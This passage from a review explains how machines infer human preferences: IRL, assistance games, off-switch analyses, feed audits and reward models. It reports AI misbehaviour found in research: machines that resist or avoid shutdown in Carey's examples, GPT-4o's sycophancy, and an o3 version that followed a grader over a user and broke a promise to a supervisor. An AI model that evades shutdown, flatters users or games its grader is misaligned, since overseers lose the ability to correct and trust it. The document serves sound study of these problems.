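The table shows how often the person took the action that each method predicted as most likely, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with one fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| IRL with foresight that depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

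The more realistic model of planning clearly improved the predictions of IRL, but copying still did better in these familiar tasks.

The new method inferred similar rewards to standard IRL, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for driving. When Kim and colleagues reran the new method, the correlations between runs were only slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The better predictions therefore came mainly from a better account of how people plan. For example, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten kinds of road-crossing situation that the researchers compared. People still waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them, since a person can want to cross but wait for a gap.

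These results are milder than those from the simulations with strong biases, perhaps because assuming that people have unlimited foresight is a less serious error in tasks that last seconds. They do not show which method came closer to what people wanted, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

A better behavioural model cannot help if a person's demonstrations contain no information about something that matters to her. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

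Their method gives each feature of the task its own version of *β*, which represents how much the person attended to that feature. If this value is close to zero for the laptop, any preference about the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. In combining the two sets, it relies more on the new demonstrations to learn about the named feature and more on the original ones for everything else.

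In simulations, this usually recovered the true rewards with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. The researchers then tested the request itself with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the robot two tasks under three conditions, giving three demonstrations per task in each condition. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's learned behaviour, where 1 is the full range between the best and worst available movements.

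| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no information | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, and most of it depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore helped largely because it identified what the person was paying attention to, which let the robot use a better behavioural model.

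There is some evidence that the request changed what people did. They usually reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after watching the robot's attempt they often misidentified the problem. But the explanations did not significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 people preferred them, while five preferred to see the robot's attempt.

The study made the robot's task easier in two ways. The robot always named the right feature, because the researchers chose it, and participants had been told in advance to keep the cup away from the laptop. Someone teaching a robot at home might not care about the laptop, and asking her to demonstrate the right distance could lead her to show a preference she does not have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version should first ask whether the feature matters to her.

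## Assistance games between a person and a machine

When the robot arm named a feature and asked for new demonstrations, it relied on something that standard IRL leaves out. The person knew that the robot was learning from her, and could change what she did to help it. An assistance game includes this in the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game with two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same environment and always receive the same reward:

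*R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ)*

The parameter *θ* stands for what the person wants, and only the person knows its value. The machine starts with a prior over *θ* and updates that prior as it watches what the person does.

In an assistance game, the machine always aims to maximise the person's reward, rather than adopting the rewards it infers as its own. For example, a machine that watches Dana every morning will infer that coffee has a high reward for Dana. If it adopted that reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it would have a reason to bring Dana a coffee.

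Standard IRL also assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a machine to make one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a good teacher might explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and the machine might ask what a button does.

### Teaching by demonstration

One example shows how much teaching can help. A person and a machine make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two items. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The machine knows only that the two values add up to 1, and it expects her to act as if she were alone.

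| The person makes | Worth | Paperclip value the machine infers | The machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the machine's turn. Someone acting alone would make one of each only if both were equally valuable to her. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A person who knows how the machine learns therefore has a good reason to break the assumption it learns from.

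Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the machine learned little about anywhere else. In one example, a demonstrator who was teaching visited both good areas. Teaching worked best when the machine modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable. The machine learned nothing if it modelled the behaviour as random. If it modelled the behaviour as perfect, many reward functions led to the same route, so the teacher could not show which one was right.

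These teachers were simulated, but the robot-arm study suggests that real people adapt their demonstrations too.

A machine can learn more from a person who is teaching if it expects to be taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one. The "side" shape has both new blocks at the side, while the "mixed" shape has one at the side and the other on top.

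Suppose the robot initially gives the side shape a probability of 20%. If the person puts a block at the side, a robot that uses standard IRL raises this only to 33%, because someone building the mixed shape might also start there. It then puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. They therefore build the mixed shape wherever the person starts.

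A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top to avoid confusion. It therefore treats a block at the side as a clear request for the side shape. The cost is that it can misread someone who isn't teaching. If the robot's prior is accurate, and people who want the mixed shape and act as if alone start in either place equally often, the pair builds the right shape this often:

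| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses standard IRL | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects teaching | 60% | 100% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control. In this example, a person who gets the wrong shape can learn to start on top next time, whereas with standard IRL, someone who wants the side shape has no move that works. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the idea only on this small task, without real people.

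### Why a machine might let itself be switched off

The same uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to book Dana a weekly table at the far café. It assigns a 70% probability to the booking being worth 4 to Dana and a 30% probability to it being worth −6.

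| What the machine does | Expected value to Dana |
|---|---|
| Books without asking | 1.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits, and Dana always judges correctly | 2.8 |
| Waits, and Dana judges correctly 80% of the time | 1.9 |
| Waits, and Dana judges correctly 55% of the time | 0.7 |

Waiting helps because Dana's decision gives the machine information about whether the booking would be good for her. If she always judges correctly, she will stop the machine only when the booking would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

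The argument holds only if the machine is uncertain and the person is fairly sensible. In the example, the machine should book without asking if Dana judges correctly less than 61% of the time. If the machine were certain the booking was worth 4, it would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose something if Dana might make a mistake. We sometimes want a machine not to defer to the person, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

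But the machine may be wrong about the person's judgement. Suppose Dana would judge the booking correctly 90% of the time, but the machine has seen her give in to doughnuts and estimates that she would be right only 55% of the time. It therefore books without asking, even though waiting would be worth 2.3 to her.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible. They also assumed that the machine could learn about the person's wishes only from her use of the switch. With another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

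*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed some earlier assumptions about the machine's beliefs and the person's mistakes. It showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Carey's counterexamples

All these results assume that the machine's reward function is right except for the unknown *θ*. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if programmers make a mistake in the rest of it. In its example, a person is equally likely to be either of two kinds. A risky action is worth 2 to one kind and −50 to the other, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the −50 as +54.

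The machine can infer from an order to shut down which kind of person it is working for. But the faulty machine rates the risky action highest for both kinds, so it has no reason to stop. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the person expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

If programmers make the machine obey the switch regardless of its calculations, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid situations where the switch is available if it can. If programmers reward the machine for shutting down, a large reward makes even a machine that works properly shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward only offsets the machine's expected loss, the machine will avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

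The error in these examples is in the reward function, not in the machine's model of how the person acts, but Carey argues that a wrong prior could have similar effects. Checking the machine's predictions may not reveal the problem. In another example, a machine treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts a person's orders perfectly, because it sees only one action she could order, but it always does the bad one. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to check thoroughly and works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

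### From small games to Minecraft

Finding the best strategy for an assistance game takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later. The original paper reduced the problem to a POMDP in which the machine only has to track the current state and its belief about *θ*. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the requirement that the person be rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated people taught the machines, and the machines took this into account.

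*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and a machine who learn to work together over many rounds. Its algorithms guarantee results that approach about 63% of the best possible value. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Many practical systems avoid part of the difficulty by fixing a model of the person and finding the machine's best response to it. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) assume that the person has a joint plan for herself and the machine, and that her words describe part of it. If she asks for "the red key" and there are several, the machine considers which one would open a door on the way to her likely goal. The system uses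 a language model to estimate how likely she would be to use those words under each plan, then combines this with evidence from her actions using Bayes' rule. It outperformed GPT-4V, an older model that handles images and text, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters.

In their method, the machine learns about the joint plan only from the person's actions and words. An outside observer can learn from what both players do, but a machine that treated its own actions as evidence might wrongly infer from not having moved yet that the person didn't need help.

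The largest test with real people used a version of the building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house that only the player could see in advance. There were over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. Each correct block added 1 to the shared reward and each incorrect block subtracted 1.

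An assistant trained with a standard trial-and-error method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, then uses these predictions to plan. The middle columns of the table come from tests with a simulated player. The ratings, on a 1-to-5 scale, come from 16 people who each built one house under all four conditions.

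| Assistant | Simulated player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them.

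The quality of the assistant depended heavily on the model of the player used in training. Players modelled as reward maximisers finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players. This model finished 26% of a house in the same time. The recordings used to build it came from only five people, so although an assistant needs some data about human behaviour, it may not need much.

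Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as a possible replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models to give answers that people rate highly. A model trained on ratings can benefit from fooling the people who give them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so fooling that person gains nothing. In Minecraft, the program had an exact plan of the house and could count the correct blocks during training, but no such plan exists for most things people want from a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written descriptions of tasks and having another language model judge the results, but the judge's mistakes would then become part of the reward.

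### Asking or acting

Most people can say what they want, so an assistant also has to decide when to ask. Suppose choosing the right café for Dana is worth 1, choosing the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her subtracts 0.1 for the time she spends answering. Asking is then worth 0.9, so a machine that is 51% sure should ask, but one that is 99% sure should choose. If Dana can correct a wrong choice, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, then choosing is worth about 0.95 even at 51%, so the machine should choose and let her correct it.

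*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that calculates whether to ask the user a question. A language model generates possible user goals and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. The system asks only if the expected improvement in its actions outweighs the burden of asking. A system that asked whatever would reduce its uncertainty most could ask questions whose answers would not change what it does.

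In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 59% of these preferences when its examples included the user's own profile and 56% when they didn't, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked, so using the answers well mattered too. In a separate question-answering test with a small language model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers.

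Language models that reasoned for longer without this calculation tended to ask fewer questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. But all the users were simulated, and real users may be less patient with questions or reply to them in ways that no simulator would. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check some of the simulator's decisions about whether to accept an answer, and they agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases.

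### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics object to the goal itself. An assistance game assumes that some value of *θ* correctly describes what the person wants, and that the machine only has to find it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function someone has, but not uncertainty about whether she has one at all. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

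Suppose Dana has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick mother, and cannot say that either is better. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year would settle it in favour of the job. It probably wouldn't, so Dana's preferences seem incomplete. But every reward function the machine considers must rank the job above staying, below it, or equal to it. If the machine saw Dana hesitate, it might infer that the options were about equal and that it could safely choose for her.

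Defenders can drop the assumption that a person has a single ranking of options and still model her preferences. For example, a machine could keep a set of reward functions for Dana, act only when they all agree, and otherwise leave the decision to her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch analysis to options that a person cannot compare. This answers the claim that the mathematics cannot handle incomplete preferences, but a machine that leaves such decisions to Dana does less in the cases where she most wants help.

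Preferences also change, but the original definition keeps *θ* fixed throughout the game. The tastes of the film viewer studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are also fixed, although she is still discovering them. People often work out what they want during a conversation, so *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list of possible preferences with goals written in ordinary language, which the system adds to and ranks again as the conversation continues. The paper reports that this improved alignment with what users intended, compared with systems that did not track goals explicitly.

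A machine can track a change in a person's goals more easily than it can decide whether the new goals should count. If it recommends cheap coffee until Dana comes to like it, the recommendation will look successful when judged by her current goals. To identify a problem with this influence, the machine would need a rule about which influences on her are acceptable, and it cannot learn that rule from her later behaviour.

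Social roles cause a different problem. A machine has to account for a barista's role when it infers what the barista wants, but it also has its own role. If it works behind the counter, it should serve customers in order, even if the person it is helping would prefer to serve a friend first. The standard game has only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of groups with competing aims to future work.

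The most practical defence is to interpret *θ* more narrowly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that it can stand for any information that defines the shared task, such as the tests a program has to pass. A machine behind the counter could then be uncertain about which drink a customer ordered while following fixed rules about respecting the queue. This keeps the useful parts of the assistance game, including the machine's reasons to ask questions and accept correction, without requiring one reward function for a person's whole life. Someone still has to choose the task and the rules, and those choices are normative assumptions that the machine cannot learn by watching the barista.

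## Evidence from feeds and language models in use

Machines already infer what hundreds of millions of people want, usually without anything like an assistance game. Social media feeds learn from clicks and replies, and companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. These systems rely on a very simple behavioural model. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that recommender systems treat actions as reliable signs of preference, although a shopper who clicks on a product may only be exploring or comparing. They propose having a language model reconstruct which alternatives the shopper could see, then suggest beliefs that would explain the click.

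### What people engage with and what they ask for

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from such behaviour, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the difference between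 the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the engagement ranking chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, which suggests they preferred it. But when asked, people liked its tweets only slightly more overall and liked its political tweets less.

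Because each participant rated both sets of tweets, differences in whom people chose to follow cannot explain these results. But the audit compared two complete rankings, so it cannot show which of the ten signals caused the difference. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Neither clicks nor survey answers can settle the normative question of whether this feed is better for the reader.

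A later audit suggests that replies may be part of the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values participants said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The table breaks this down by party and adds the posts that users engaged with.

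| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues cite weights that Twitter published in 2023, under which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose Dana likes 10% of the posts she values and 1% of the posts she dislikes, but replies to 4% of the posts she values and 6% of those she dislikes. With a weight of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, a post she values scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.18, and one she dislikes scores 0.01 + 27 × 0.06 = 1.63. Even with perfect predictions of what Dana does, the ranking would put the posts she dislikes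 first.

Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally. Their engagement data covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 7% of those actions were replies, so the figures for replies rest on few cases. In a repeat of the study, the values the ranking promoted again conflicted with Democrats' values but aligned very slightly with Republicans'.

### Reward models as Boltzmann rationality

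Developers of language models often collect preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual rule for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))*

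*R* is the reward of each answer, and *α* sets how reliably people pick the better one. The formula is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with *α* in place of *β*. Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose answer A with probability exp(*α*R(A)) / (exp(*α*R(A)) + exp(*α*R(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*α*R(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting a reward model is therefore a simple kind of IRL, in which the actor is the person rating the answers and each choice takes a single step.

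The rule still treats every mistake as random and ignores what the rater knows and why an answer is appealing. Suppose a correct answer is really worth 3 more to Dana than an incorrect one, and *α* = 1. The table shows what a reward model would infer from many of her choices if she departed from the rule in different ways.

| How Dana chooses | Picks the correct answer | Inferred advantage of the correct answer |
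|---|---|---|
| As the rule assumes | 95% | 3.0 |
| Clicks at random 10% of the time | 91% | 2.3 |
| Notices the error 20% of the time and otherwise guesses | 59% | 0.4 |
| Sees every error, but flattery adds 4 to the incorrect answer's appeal | 27% | −1.0 |

Careless clicks shrink the apparent advantage but leave the answers in the right order. An error that Dana seldom notices almost removes the advantage, and flattery reverses it. Collecting more ratings would only make the reward model more certain of the wrong order. A language model that learns during training to score highly on this reward will then produce more flattery than the raters saw.

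### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

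A thumbs-up is a little like Dana's choice outside the doughnut shop. If she asks whether to leave her job and open a café, she may like an enthusiastic answer now but a year later regret following it. A system that learns only from her immediate reaction won't learn about that regret.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured their ratings, choices between answers and usage. The new reward signal was based on much the same kinds of behaviour, so the tests could easily miss the same error. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

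The case shows that approval can rise while a system gets worse by its developer's own standard, but not how much the thumbs-up data contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model trained with and without the data, and it describes no such comparison.

### Inferring what language models value

Researchers have also applied these methods with the language model as the actor. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward with IRL from pairs of outputs, a toxic one from before the training and a non-toxic one from after it. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

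They also trained new models with the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% it reached with the original reward. For the larger one, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward had lowered it only to 22.2%, so this comparison is a weak test.

Several different rewards fitted about equally well, some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but the model's outputs give no reason to choose one over another. The researchers also knew which goal they were looking for and selected the pairs accordingly, which someone auditing a model for an unknown goal could not do.

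Bou and colleagues instead keep a probability for each possible reward and check that the range of likely rewards narrows as they add data. They report that training with the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true one. They treat a widening range as a possible sign that the behavioural model is wrong. But a narrowing range does not prove that the model is right. In the doughnut example, Ruth grew more certain of a false conclusion.

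Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. In one of its scenarios, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake that the speaker would give one star. The speaker can choose from eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The model assumes that the speaker adds up three kinds of utility:

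*total utility = ω₁ × informing the listener + ω₂ × making the listener feel good + ω₃ × appearing to have a chosen balance of honesty and kindness*

Murthy and colleagues gave such scenarios to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and inferred the weights from the models' choices. When instructed to make people feel good, the models put little weight on informing the listener or on the listener's feelings, and a lot on appearances. The researchers had predicted this pattern for sycophancy. The result is suggestive, but they had not tested the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

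In another experiment, they followed two open models through training with two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback. A language model's apparent values may therefore come largely from its earlier training, which is another reason not to attribute a behaviour like sycophancy to user ratings alone.

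The weights summarise choices among eight replies, on the assumption that three goals explain the choices. A model could make the same choices by imitating polite people, without pursuing any of those goals. The method could still help predict how the model will reply to someone who has baked a bad cake.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

A machine that correctly infers what a person wants may not be rewarded for providing it. The seller in the fruit simulations inferred buyers' tastes so that it could charge them more. An assistance game rules this out by giving the machine the same reward as the person. A language model's reward in training comes from a grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The model may learn to do what the grader rewards even when it correctly infers that the user wants something else.

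*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. In its written reasoning, the model set the request aside in favour of the grader. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. Usually, the grader rewards what the user wants, so a model that serves the user behaves exactly like one that serves the grader.

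To separate the two motives, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed, much as Ruth could by showing Dana a map. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies switch to the style their own grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader.

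The documents have to describe both the users and the grader, because a model whose goal is to serve users might otherwise assume that they share the grader's taste. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after learning that EU law required it, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of one o3 training run. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, developers or EU law at later stages, while the balance among the others changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

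| What the documents described | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. At the late stage, the model was honest far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour in an ordinary test would therefore be weak evidence that it cared about what its developers wanted.

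The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they had chosen. It usually identified whom a model had learned to please, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. Differences in how convincing the documents are could also skew the results towards one party, but this would not explain why the same documents had a larger effect at later stages.

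This experiment gives better evidence of cause than the feed audits or the GPT-4o case because the researchers changed a belief and compared the results, but they did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning independently. They checked whether later versions absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend. The increase was smaller and less certain in some coding tests. All four stages came from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.
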